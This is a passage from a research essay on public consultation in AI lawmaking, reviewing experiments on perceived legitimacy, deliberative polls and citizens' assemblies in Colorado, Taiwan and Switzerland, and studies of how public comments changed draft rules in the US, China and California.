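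Writing a comment had no general effect on support. It lowered support in the United States and raised it in Canada. The description of a careful process raised support, even without any claim that the drafters had changed anything. In the five-article experiment, a similar description had no significant effect. Hirschl and Hudson think it is hard to convey a fair process when attention is on a few specific wording choices.

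A person reading a long statute cannot easily tell what the public changed, and may rely on the government's account of the process. Someone who cares about a single clause, such as a ban on emotion recognition at work, can check that clause. Consultation on a whole AI law could therefore win more general support than consultation on one disputed provision, even if the public has the same influence on the text. This is less encouraging for citizens than for governments, because if an account of a fair process raises support without any change to the text, people's belief that a law is legitimate is poor evidence that consultation changed it.

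The Belgian result appears to contradict this, since a minipublic that the government ignored did clear damage. The most likely reason is that the invented newspaper told readers that the government had rejected the recommendations, whereas Hirschl and Hudson's respondents had to work it out from a revised text. A government might escape blame for ignoring early advice if nobody compares the advice with the law, but journalists and advocacy groups often do.

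### Who gets invited

Businesses write many of the longer submissions to consultations on AI. Rasmussen and Reher, in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, tested how much the mix of participants matters to the public. In 2019 they surveyed about 9,400 people in Britain, Germany and the United States. Each respondent read two invented stories, one about tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and one about limits on sugar in drinks. In each story, parliament had invited equal numbers of business groups and cause groups (environmental or consumer organisations) to a hearing, more of one kind than the other, or neither.

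The researchers also varied at random what parliament decided, which groups liked the decision, and what the public thought. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether the process was fair, whether it was democratic, and whether policymakers had considered everyone relevant. Compared with a balanced hearing, the average rating fell by

- 0.95 points if parliament invited neither kind of group,
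- 0.49 points if business groups outnumbered cause groups,
- 0.33 points if cause groups outnumbered business groups.

A hearing that favoured business was therefore still rated about 0.45 points better than inviting no groups. This counts against skipping consultation altogether on the grounds that industry might dominate it. Giving the under-represented side the decision it wanted generally did not make up for the imbalance. Ratings fell further when business groups dominated the hearing and also got their way at the other side's expense.

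People minded business dominance more if they thought that business groups had more money than cause groups and spoke for less of society. This could be a particular problem for AI rules, because a few very rich companies hold much of the technical knowledge. But in Rasmussen and Reher's experiment, parliaments chose which groups to consult. People might blame the ministry less when anyone can send in a comment and companies simply send more. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test open consultations.

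Timing may also affect perceived fairness indirectly, by changing who takes part. Early consultations often concern broad options, on which an ordinary citizen can have an opinion. Comments on a published draft tend to require legal or technical knowledge, which companies can pay for. If participation becomes more lopsided as the text gets more specific, a late consultation may seem less fair for that reason alone.

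### Procedures compared with results

A conjoint experiment presents invented options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to people. Rasmussen and Reher used this design in their study of hearings. Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski used it in *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance* to compare how much procedures and results matter to 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Respondents chose between fictitious commissions that would plan and build a major public transport project in their region (Democratic Audit, *Why it's not just about the outcome*, 2018).

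The quality of the commission's results mattered most. Opportunities for citizens to influence the commission and the way it conducted its business also made it more attractive, largely regardless of whether its results were good or bad. Strebel and colleagues also varied the commission's formal power, and citizen influence mattered somewhat more when that power was high.

For AI rules, this would suggest that a regulator able to write binding codes needs public input more than an advisory council does. Statutes often give a regulator such powers and leave the details for later. In that case, a consultation held before parliament voted may not be enough, because the regulator that fills in the details did not yet exist. Strebel and colleagues varied how much power the commission had, but not when citizens could influence it.

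In *(When) Does Citizen Engagement affect Legitimacy?*, Rasmussen and Reher used a conjoint experiment to present invented cases of policymaking to a random sample of 3,000 Danes. They expected people to prefer processes with more discussion and more participants. According to their later summary in *Public Opinion towards Citizen Participation in Policy-making*, respondents generally didn't care whether or how citizens had taken part. They cared whether the decision matched what the participants and the wider public wanted.

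These results conflict less than they seem to, because in both Denmark and Belgium people responded to whether the government acted on what citizens had said. The studies still differ on whether asking people has any value in itself. The 1990 laboratory study suggests that it does for people who speak, and Strebel and colleagues' respondents gave it some weight, while the Danes gave it almost none. The hearings experiment found a large effect, but its questions were about the process. One was whether policymakers had considered all relevant views, and people who had just read that parliament invited neither side would naturally say no. The results were similar for the other two questions, so the wording of that one explains at most part of the effect.

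### From invented stories to AI laws

None of these experiments concerned AI rules, and none randomly assigned a consultation to one of the four moments. Transport, sugar and wind power are also easier to judge than AI. Van Dijk and Lefevere chose transport partly because people have everyday experience of it and can compare the options. Someone who doesn't know whether a model audit is useful might rely more on how the government reached its decision, or might ignore the subject altogether.

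The stories also told respondents, in a few paragraphs, who had taken part and how the government had responded. Most citizens never learn either about a real consultation, so its average effect on the public should be much smaller. About a third of the Belgian respondents failed the researchers' check that they had followed the story properly, and the effects were somewhat larger among those who passed. The Belgian panel also overrepresented men, older people, graduates and people interested in politics.

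The respondents were private individuals with nothing at stake, whereas an AI law mainly binds companies. Being willing to accept an invented decision minutes after reading about it is also very different from accepting a real one for years.

Researchers could run a better test fairly cheaply. Respondents would all read about the same AI law, but the consultation would happen at one of four points: before drafting, on a published draft, between enactment and effect, or after the rules apply. For each point, the government would adopt all, some or none of the advice. These twelve versions, plus one with no consultation, make thirteen groups. At the Belgian study's 620 people per group, the test would need about 8,060 respondents, fewer than Rasmussen and Reher surveyed on hearings. If timing matters only because it affects how much advice the government can adopt, ratings should be the same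 at all four points whenever adoption is the same. If people dislike late consultation in itself, as the 1990 students did, later consultations should score lower even when the government adopts all the advice.

Finding out whether the effect lasts would be harder. Hirschl and Hudson lost about half of the respondents in one experiment and two-thirds in the other, even though the gap between their two surveys was short. A study that ran from an AI law's first consultation until the law took effect would have to keep its respondents for several years, and what they heard in that time about elections, lobbying and the AI systems themselves could also affect their views.

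## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI

Since 2023, organisers in several countries have brought ordinary people together to discuss real AI rules, with reading material and experts to question. Some of these exercises took place before a draft existed and some after a legislature had voted, so they give some idea of what citizens can contribute at each stage. They can't show what the same people would have said at a different stage, because each exercise happened once and had its own subject.

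| Exercise | Participants | Moment | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel on AI, November 2023 | 11 | Before drafting | Connected by Data, a campaign group |
| Belgian citizens' panel, February to April 2024 | 60 | After negotiators had agreed the EU's AI Act, before its formal adoption | Belgian government |
| Taiwanese assembly, March 2024 | 447 | While officials were drafting one bill and parliament was considering another | Digital ministry, with two universities |
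| Colorado poll, October 2025 | 202 from across the US, 52 from Colorado | Between enactment and effect | Stanford University |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | Before drafting | Two universities |

Taiwan's ministry called its event an assembly, but it was really a deliberative poll, with surveys before and after the discussion.

### A poll on Colorado's law before it took effect

Of the five, only the Colorado poll asked the public about an AI law that had already been enacted. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, directs the Stanford lab that ran it. The 254 participants discussed the law's proposals on AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, on consumers' rights, and on the legal responsibilities of companies that build and use AI, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The law covered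 software that makes predictions and decisions about people, and the poll did not cover chatbots or other generative AI. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

The legislature had passed the law 17 months earlier, and it was due to take effect in another eight months, so participants could discuss specific duties. But by October 2025 the legislature had already failed to agree on amendments, and companies and advocacy groups had long since taken sides.

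Governor Jared Polis's working group began its talks in the same month. Its hand-picked members met in private, often with business and technology groups on one side, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Colorado therefore had two simultaneous consultations on one statute. Stanford's involved a sample of the public but had no power over the text. The bill that replaced the law came from the governor's group of insiders.

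Some legislators may have read the poll, but they were also under federal pressure. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), that pressure included a presidential order criticizing state laws on algorithmic discrimination and a lawsuit against the Colorado statute.

### What 52 people can show

If half of the 52 Coloradans supported a clause after the discussion, support among all Coloradans, had they gone through the same discussion, could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, even if the 52 were a perfectly random sample. The table gives this margin of error for both samples, and how large the gap between participants and their control group must be to be statistically significant by the usual 95% standard.

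| Sample | Participants | Control group | Margin of error for participants | Gap needed between participants and control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 202 | 273 | ±7 points | 9 points |
| Colorado | 52 | 67 | ±14 points | 18 points |

Deliberative polls gain some precision by asking the same people twice. If six of the 52 moved from opposing a clause to supporting it and nobody moved the other way, the 12-point change would probably be real. But if three people moved the other way, twelve would have to move in favour, a net change of 17 points, to give similar confidence.

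These figures probably overstate the precision of the results, because people in the same discussion group influence one another. If the Coloradans sat in groups of ten, as the Taiwanese did, there were only about five groups, and one persuasive member could move a fifth of the sample. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, 52 people give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 16 points.

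The Colorado sample could still detect a very large change, like the 40-point fall in support for individual accounts in the Japanese pension poll. Participants could also raise arguments that legislators hadn't considered, which doesn't take a large sample. But the sample could not show whether a narrow majority of the state wanted to keep the duty of care.

The national sample is more precise, but most of its members live outside Colorado and would never vote for the people who decided the law's future. Their views are more useful to the many other states with AI bills. A large survey that presents arguments is a cheaper way to measure national opinion. In summer 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 US adults about requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives to pass a government test. Majorities of 59 to 69% found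 the arguments against such rules convincing. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the public was more wary of unconstrained AI than of regulation. A sample that size has a margin of error under three points, but respondents considered the arguments without a discussion group or experts to question.

### Taiwan's assembly and the anti-fraud law

The best-known claim that a public deliberation on AI produced a law comes from Taiwan. In early 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people and got 1,760 valid responses. On 23 March, 447 people met online for an afternoon, in 44 groups of about ten, to discuss how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information. Twelve groups were made up of digital industry workers. Software allotted speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk, and the groups then put questions to a panel of experts, according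 to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*.

The organisers matched the participants to the population by age, sex and region, but failed to match them by education or type of work. About 88% had at least a college degree. The organisers aimed for 54% to need a computer or the internet for work, as in the national workforce, but 93% did. The group was probably much more at ease with technology than the average Taiwanese person or the pensioners whom online scammers often target.

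Support for regulating platforms was already very high before participants discussed it. The ministry published the share in favour after the discussion and how much that share had changed, which together give the earlier share.

| Proposal | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|
| The government should impose heavy fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
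| The government should suspend AI systems that breach standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should detect and label posts with AI-generated content | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously breach standards | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Most of these changes are small, and the ministry had no control group, so it could compare participants only with their own earlier answers. But nearly all the changes go in the same direction, and the ministry noted that participants became more cautious. An ordinary opinion poll would have found slightly more support for fines and labels, so the discussion did not create the consensus on them. It made a large difference only to views on the disclosure of algorithms, which more than a quarter of the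 participants stopped supporting.

The ministry also asked whether platforms or the government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity. After deliberating, 85.3% of participants agreed that platforms should and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71.5% agreed with both. These results give legislators little help in choosing between self-regulation and supervision, although they suggest that few participants wanted to leave the matter to the platforms alone.

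Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has since claimed that the assembly's "sign of public will convinced the parliament". In another talk, Tang said more than 85% of the participants were happy with a bundle of policies, the rest could live with it, and it became law. According to the ministry's report, however, participants rated proposals separately from 0 to 10, and the remaining 15% or so on each proposal included people who opposed it as well as people in the middle.

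The order of events also makes the claim look too strong:

- In September 2023 the interior ministry approved fines for platforms that failed to remove fake investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported.
- In early March 2024, two weeks before the assembly, Tang was already urging the legislature to pass amendments to the law on electronic signatures, to make impersonation harder (Taipei Times (2024)).
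- On 23 March the assembly met.
- In May the legislature passed the signature amendments and the cabinet sent it an anti-fraud bill, which it passed in July, on Tang's own timeline.
- On 31 July the anti-fraud law came into force, with duties for online advertising platforms among others, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*.

In the weeks after the assembly, Tang told a group of visiting students that all three parties in parliament had endorsed the signature amendments and were competing only over how quickly government bodies should have to adopt digital signatures, so parliament hardly needed convincing on that issue. Tang also described which websites the anti-fraud bill would leave out, according to *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, an account of how Taiwan responds to foreign information manipulation,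 Yu (2024) dates the shift of government and parliamentary priorities towards fighting fraud to 2022.

The assembly could still have influenced details. The ministry reported that the anti-fraud draft would make platforms disclose when an advertisement used a deepfake of someone, and the participants strongly favoured labels. But the ministry wrote only that the draft was in line with public expectations, a weaker claim than Tang's. Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, records the event's impact as changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. Showing that the assembly changed the draft's content would require comparing the draft as it stood on 22 March with the version the cabinet approved in May.

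The bill's penalties don't settle whether the assembly influenced it either. Chin reported in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* that platforms would face fines of NT$2.5 million to NT$25 million for ignoring an order to remove an advertisement. The 2023 police rules had set fines of NT$120,000 for each of the first five offences. The increase is consistent with the assembly's support for heavy fines, but also with two years of growing political concern about fraud. Still, I think it would go too far to say the assembly had no role, since a minister who can point to an assembly of 447 citizens has an easier time with the platforms.

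Taiwan had opened a centre for testing AI products in December 2023, and Tang told technology companies that the assemblies would help to define qualities such as integrity, which the centre could not test automatically. On 17 April the ministry presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and invited them to submit their language models for testing, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Tang also said the ministry aimed to hold at least two assemblies a year. Of the five exercises, this one came closest to promising that the results would be written into a text, but the text was a set of test criteria for companies that chose to take part, rather than a statute.

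Trust in the ministry rose by 9.2 points, to 68.2%. That is a sizeable gain for one afternoon, but it covers only people who attended. Tang has said that impersonation scam advertisements fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect, and that the problem is "all but solved". This claim covers only advertisements. *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey*, by the Taiwan FactCheck Center, found that 75% of respondents had received suspicious investment messages. That result is compatible with a fall in scam advertisements, because scammers can move from advertisements, which the law regulates closely, to private messages.

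Taiwan also held a smaller discussion in December 2024, while its general AI law was still a draft. vTaiwan, a volunteer-run project for public discussion of legislation, ran a workshop on AI regulation where participants rated five statements before and after talking. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) measures how far apart their answers were. The spread shrank by a quarter on one statement but by only 5% on another. Discussion doesn't reliably bring people's views closer, so a government that wants consensus from an early consultation may get only a clearer account of the disagreement.

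### Assemblies without a bill to discuss

Citizens in the Swiss assembly chose the questions themselves. EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Switzerland had no general AI law, though in February 2025 its government had decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and prepare the necessary legal changes.

According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 of them volunteered for all four days, from whom the organisers drew 40 by weighted lot. Self-selection raised the share of university graduates from 44% of those who answered to 49% of the volunteers, and lowered the share of people on the political right from 11% to 7%. The weighted draw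 brought graduates down to 37.5% and the right up to 8%, but the members were still unusually regular voters.

They spent the first weekend hearing from experts and two members of parliament and picking out issues. On the second weekend they reduced eight groups of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals. These included

- a new federal office for AI,
- an independent body to audit whether AI tools meet ethical standards,
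- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses,
- a label certifying that a human made a work,
- more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people keep meeting in person.

A ministry that had already drafted an AI bill would probably not have asked about scouts, which supports the argument that early consultation lets people redefine the problem. But most of the proposals are far from legal text. One is for the authorities to adopt legislation and create the audit body, but it doesn't specify whom the body would audit or what it could do to them. If Switzerland later creates such a body, it will be hard to tell whether the assembly was responsible, because many governments and advocacy groups have had the same idea.

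The assembly's priorities also differed from those of the 734 people surveyed. The survey asked for up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Privacy and data protection received 36% of the answers, and unemployment and support for workers received 9%. The assembly made work one of its five issues, while data protection became part of a broader issue about responsible use. Discussion may have persuaded members that jobs mattered more, or the 40 members may have differed from the 734 from the start. Either way, Lafont worries about this kind of gap, because a citizen who ranked privacy first would find the assembly's priorities unfamiliar.

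In their preamble, members of this early consultation wrote that AI may be developing too fast for politics, and they called on the authorities to act without delay. EPFL and a private foundation paid for the assembly, and no public authority had agreed to respond to it. EPFL describes the proposals as a working basis for academic, institutional and political debate, and plans to look for ways to bring them into that debate.

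EPFL also had an interest in the subject. One of its professors gave the introductory talk on AI, and one of the proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. Members did not feel pushed, rating EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But participants can judge whether a speaker was courteous and balanced more easily than whether the organisers left out a topic. On average, members left with a more favourable view of AI.

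Two earlier panels had even less chance of shaping a text. The UK People's Panel consisted of 11 members of the public who followed events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Britain had no AI bill at the time, so the panel was early, but it was small and convened by a campaign group rather than the government. Belgium's panel had a government sponsor and 60 members, who met over three weekends during the country's presidency of the EU Council. EU negotiators had already settled the AI Act in December 2023, so the members could advise on Europe's next steps in AI, but it was too late to change the most important law on their subject.

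### Forums on companies' products

AI companies have also used deliberative polls to ask how their products should behave. Meta worked with Stanford on a forum about AI chatbots for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Non-users were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. After the discussions, the two groups' views had generally moved closer together, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024).

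That finding also matters for early consultation about laws, since most of the people consulted may not have used the technology yet. If discussion narrows the gap, an early deliberative poll may predict later opinion somewhat better than an early survey would. To find out, researchers would need to question the same people again after they had started using chatbots.

In November 2025 Stanford ran a forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft on AI agents, which plan and act for a user. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial matters. They became more open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as the user approving an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing, according to the Stanford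 Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance, but the forum's purpose was partly commercial. Stanford CDDRL's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, promised companies better "product market fit" and foresight into what users want, as well as trust and legitimacy. A company can add an approval step to its software within weeks, far faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but it can remove the step just as quickly, and users would have no legal right to object.

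Participants in Meta's chatbot forum rated it 8 out of 10 or higher in every country. Taiwanese participants gave their government's assembly 8.0, and Swiss participants gave their final report 10.4 out of 11. People seem to enjoy these events whether a ministry, a university or a company runs them. But they rate them before they know what the organiser will do with the results, so high scores are not evidence that they would accept the eventual rule. The Belgian transport experiment suggests that opinions can worsen once people learn that a government has ignored the advice.

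Companies can also cite their own forums during lawmaking. At the Taiwanese ministry's meeting in April 2024, Meta's representative, Max Chen, said the company's four-country forum had shown the same concerns that the Taiwanese had raised and the same support for labelling AI content. Chen then argued that AI-generated content isn't necessarily harmful, and that most of the discussions had reflected this too. At the time, the ministry was about to regulate platforms including Meta.

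## Comments on draft rules and how much they change the text

Unlike meetings between ministries and technology companies, such as the one in Taiwan, written comments on a published draft often leave a record detailed enough to compare what a company asked for with what the law later said. A researcher can read the draft, the letters, the final text and, in the United States, the agency's published answer to the significant letters. Most studies of such records cover US federal rules on subjects like chemicals, broadcasting and the stock market. These studies give a baseline for judging the few AI drafts that have gone through the same process.

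### How researchers study comments

One method is to code each comment by what it asked for and whether the agency agreed. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) had law students do this for 125 US rules. The students worked from the agencies' published answers, so they counted only the comments the agencies had chosen to discuss.

Researchers can now use language models to code the letters themselves. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes using a model to read more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, proposed between 1995 and 2024. The model extracted about 395,000 separate positions and matched each to the question it answered.

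A second method is to compare the proposed rule with the final one without examining the comment letters. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, used software to extract every sentence setting out what someone must, must not or may do from 954 pairs of proposed and final US rules. Only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 were dropped, 2,050 were modified, and the final rules contained 6,700 that were not in the drafts.

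The 32% is well below the 57% of provisions that Spangher and colleagues found in final rules, probably because Leahey's software matched sentences by their structure. It counted a thoroughly rewritten duty as one removal and one addition. But even if all 6,700 new obligations were old ones in new words, about 7,000 would still have disappeared, unless agencies had merged several duties into one. Agencies changed "must" to "may" in fewer than 1% of the surviving obligations. Leahey concludes that agencies mostly select from their proposed duties and do little line-by-line editing.

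A third method is to look for a commenter's words in the final rule. Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 cases in which a comment concerned a provision that the agency later modified or added, and used a language model to classify each one.

| Relation between the comment and the final provision | Share |
|---|---|
| The final rule used specific phrasing from the comment that the draft had lacked | 13.8% |
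| The agency addressed the same concern in its own words | 15.8% |
| The comment and the provision shared only a topic | 35.0% |
| The agency rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

The sample left out provisions that the agency kept as drafted, so the share of all comments that affected a rule is probably lower. Shared phrasing is the best of these clues, but it isn't conclusive either, because the agency and the commenter may both have copied a phrase from a court judgment or an industry standard.

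### Why agreement does not prove influence

Each method can show that a comment and a final rule agree, but not that the agency changed the rule because of the comment. In the SEC study, for example, firms' positions matched the SEC's drafts 64% of the time, and small private investors' positions matched them 39%. The SEC had written those drafts before any of the letters arrived, so the letters can't explain why firms' positions matched more often.

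Firms' access to the SEC may be part of the explanation. Firms that met SEC officials were about 7 percentage points more likely to agree with the draft, and 15% of firms' responses came with a meeting, compared with about 1% of small investors'. Firms' agreement exceeded the average letter-writer's by 7.9 points at the draft stage, but by only about 1.2 points in the provisions the SEC went on to adopt. When the SEC dropped a provision, small investors agreed with that outcome about 7 points more often than average. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker suggest that the SEC finds it easier to abandon an unpopular provision than to rewrite it, since a major rewrite can be legally risky. They also warn that their figures measure agreement, not the effect of the letters.

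Companies can also press for changes outside the comment process, while the comment period is running or after it has closed. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office had reviewed. Rules were more likely to change during the review if only business groups had lobbied, but not if only public interest groups had. Someone comparing the draft with the final rule could easily credit the comments with a change made during this review.

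Counting accepted comments can understate or overstate the influence of commenters. An agency that rejects nearly all of an industry's comments may already have given the industry most of what it wanted in the draft. The count also makes consultation look more powerful than it is if most of the accepted comments are minor. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that requests to clarify a rule's wording led to changes more than half the time, but that comments seeking a different policy succeeded much less often. Citations of comments can also overstate their influence. Tran and colleagues cite Love's finding, from 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text.

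### What US agencies do with comments

Wagner and colleagues chose three programmes that consult in very different ways. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) orders manufacturers to test chemicals for toxicity, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace standards, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting. The rules date from the early 1980s to 2009.

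| | EPA | OSHA | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules studied | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Comments from industry | 89% | 66% | 67% |
| Stage with most recorded contact | Before the draft | During comments and hearings | After the comment period |
| Direction of changes, where coders could tell | 91% weakened the rule | 51% stricter, 42% weaker | About two towards less regulation for each towards more |

The EPA rejected 56% of the comments and accepted 24%, and the coders couldn't classify the rest. Almost everyone who commented wanted weaker tests, so nearly all the comments that the EPA accepted weakened them. Wagner and colleagues can't tell from these figures whether the EPA's staff resisted the chemical industry or had already conceded most of what it wanted, because the staff had negotiated the drafts with the industry before publishing them. Public interest groups took no part at any stage in 31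 of the 38 rules.

OSHA also heard mainly from business, yet slightly more of its changes made the rules stricter. At least one labour group commented on 87% of its rules, and OSHA held hearings at which each side could cross-examine the other's witnesses. In two of the rules that Wagner and colleagues studied closely, on formaldehyde and asbestos, OSHA accepted far more academic and nonprofit comments than it rejected, and about as many industry comments as it rejected. This process delayed OSHA's rules, which took years, and Wagner and colleagues suggest the agency may deliberate so thoroughly that it achieves very little.

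The FCC often asked for comments before it had a definite proposal. Only 390 of the 3,408 rules that it issued between 1990 and 2007 began with a notice containing proposed text. This early consultation sometimes helped people with little money. Two petitions and 13,000 inquiries from people who wanted to run small radio stations influenced the FCC's proposal to reserve frequencies for them. The FCC later sided with them more often than with the large broadcasters.

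Early consultation is not always open to the public. The EPA and the FCC both consulted before they had a settled draft, but the FCC did so through open notices, while the EPA's early talks were mostly private negotiations with the companies it regulated. If a government consults on AI rules before drafting them instead of after publishing a draft, the process may be as open as the FCC's, or the important decisions may just move to meetings that the public doesn't know about.

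Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and nearly 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business comments influenced the final rules, and that this influence grew with business's share of the comments. An industry can lose most of its requests and still move a rule in its direction if hardly anyone asks for the opposite, so this finding can be consistent with the EPA's habit of rejecting most industry requests. Yackee and Yackee chose rules that attracted little public attention, so their result may not apply to a widely publicized AI bill. It may apply better to the later implementing rules, which get less press coverage.

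Comments sometimes protect the public but seldom change the main policy. In case studies by the political scientist Marissa Golden, which Wagner and colleagues summarise, most of the rules changed after comments, but the main policy changed in only one.

### Rules that keep changing after the comment period

Agencies often revise a rule after they have taken comments and published the final version. In *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), Wagner, West and colleagues followed 183 rules from the same three agencies and found 462 later revisions. The agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once, and had revised those rules about three and a half times each on average.

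The revisions varied widely in importance. One by OSHA corrected "of" to "or" in a table. Another, which OSHA also labelled a correction, changed "should" to "shall", which made advice on building work mandatory. In one extreme case, OSHA made 189 changes to a single rule over the years.

Only a third of the revisions went through notice and comment. For another quarter, agencies heard from outsiders in other ways, such as petitions or objections invited after publication. The EPA usually revised its chemical test rules after informal talks with manufacturers and published the changes once a year in interim final rules. Companies that had lost an argument during the comment period could therefore raise it again later, when few others were paying attention.

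These findings don't show that comments fail to make rules last, because the study had no comparison group of rules made without comment, and many revisions kept rules up to date or fixed mistakes. OSHA's revisions did not surge after changes of administration. Still, the study suggests that one round of comments, however well run, won't settle an AI rule for good.

### China's generative AI measures

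The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final version, called interim measures, on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August. Both texts are public, so anyone can compare them clause by clause.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products offered to the public in China | Exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
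| Accuracy of output | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment and registration of algorithms | Required before any public launch | Required only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
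| Users' identity | Providers must collect real names | Clause removed |
| Unlawful output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Providers must correct the problem, for example by retraining, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No amounts, only references to existing laws |
| Overuse | Providers must prevent excessive reliance by all users | Duty covers only minors |

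Nearly all of these changes helped the companies. No developer could have guaranteed that everything its language model generated was true, so the April text would have put every provider in breach from the first day. The regulator also added clauses encouraging innovation and the sharing of computing power. It kept the main political requirements, including that content uphold "core socialist values". One change added to the companies' obligations by including health among the grounds on which providers must prevent discrimination. That protects users and patients, although it probably placed little burden on the companies.

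It is much harder to say who caused the changes. The regulator did not publish the submissions, so researchers can't match requests to edits as they do for US agencies. Chinese legal scholars and people in the industry had both criticised the draft publicly, sometimes making the same points. The regulator issued the draft alone, but seven government bodies, including the economic planning commission and the science ministry, issued the final text together. Those two had their own reasons to want a growing AI industry. Bargaining inside the government may therefore have softened the text as much as the comments did.

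In China, a published draft changed a great deal in three months, but the record contains little evidence that ordinary citizens caused the changes.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California left a much fuller record. The state's privacy agency, which voters created through a ballot measure in 2020, had to write rules on businesses' use of automated decision-making. It consulted several times:

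- In February and March 2023 it asked for preliminary comments, before it had published any draft.
- From late 2023 its board debated staff drafts in public meetings.
- From November 2024 to February 2025 it took formal comments on a proposed text.
- In May and June 2025 it took comments on a narrower version.

The board adopted the rules in July 2025, and they gave businesses until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

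The agency cut the rules sharply between the proposal and the final text. The proposal covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which could include software that scores job applicants for a manager. The final rules cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The agency removed the proposed duties for profiling people for behavioural advertising, profiling in public places and training automated systems. It also dropped insurance and criminal justice from the list of important decisions and deleted all references to artificial intelligence.

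Business groups, including the state chamber of commerce, had asked the agency to narrow the definition and drop the advertising provisions. Unions and privacy groups had asked it to keep the broader coverage, and lost on most of these points. But the rules kept the framework they had supported. People still have the right to be notified before a business uses such a system for an important decision about them, to get an explanation, and in many cases to opt out. The rules still cover decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare.

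Business comments appear to have changed the text, but the agency was also under pressure from outside the comment process. State legislators had told it that it was exceeding its powers, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom warned it in a letter about harm to California's technology industry. The board had already discussed narrowing the rules earlier that month, so the letter can't be the whole explanation.

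The agency had also consulted before drafting, but this didn't prevent a long fight over the draft, perhaps because companies had much more to object to once they could read a definition.

### Requests for comment without a rule

Aaronson and Moreno studied three consultations, none of which concerned binding rules, so any influence the public had would appear in reports and plans. In the United States, the telecommunications agency NTIA asked whether the government should restrict AI models whose parameters anyone can download. Its request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

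About a third of the individuals who commented were anonymous, and this group strongly favoured open models. In July 2024 the NTIA advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks. This was close to what the anonymous commenters and the companies releasing open models wanted, but the NTIA's report didn't explain how the comments had influenced it. On 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns".

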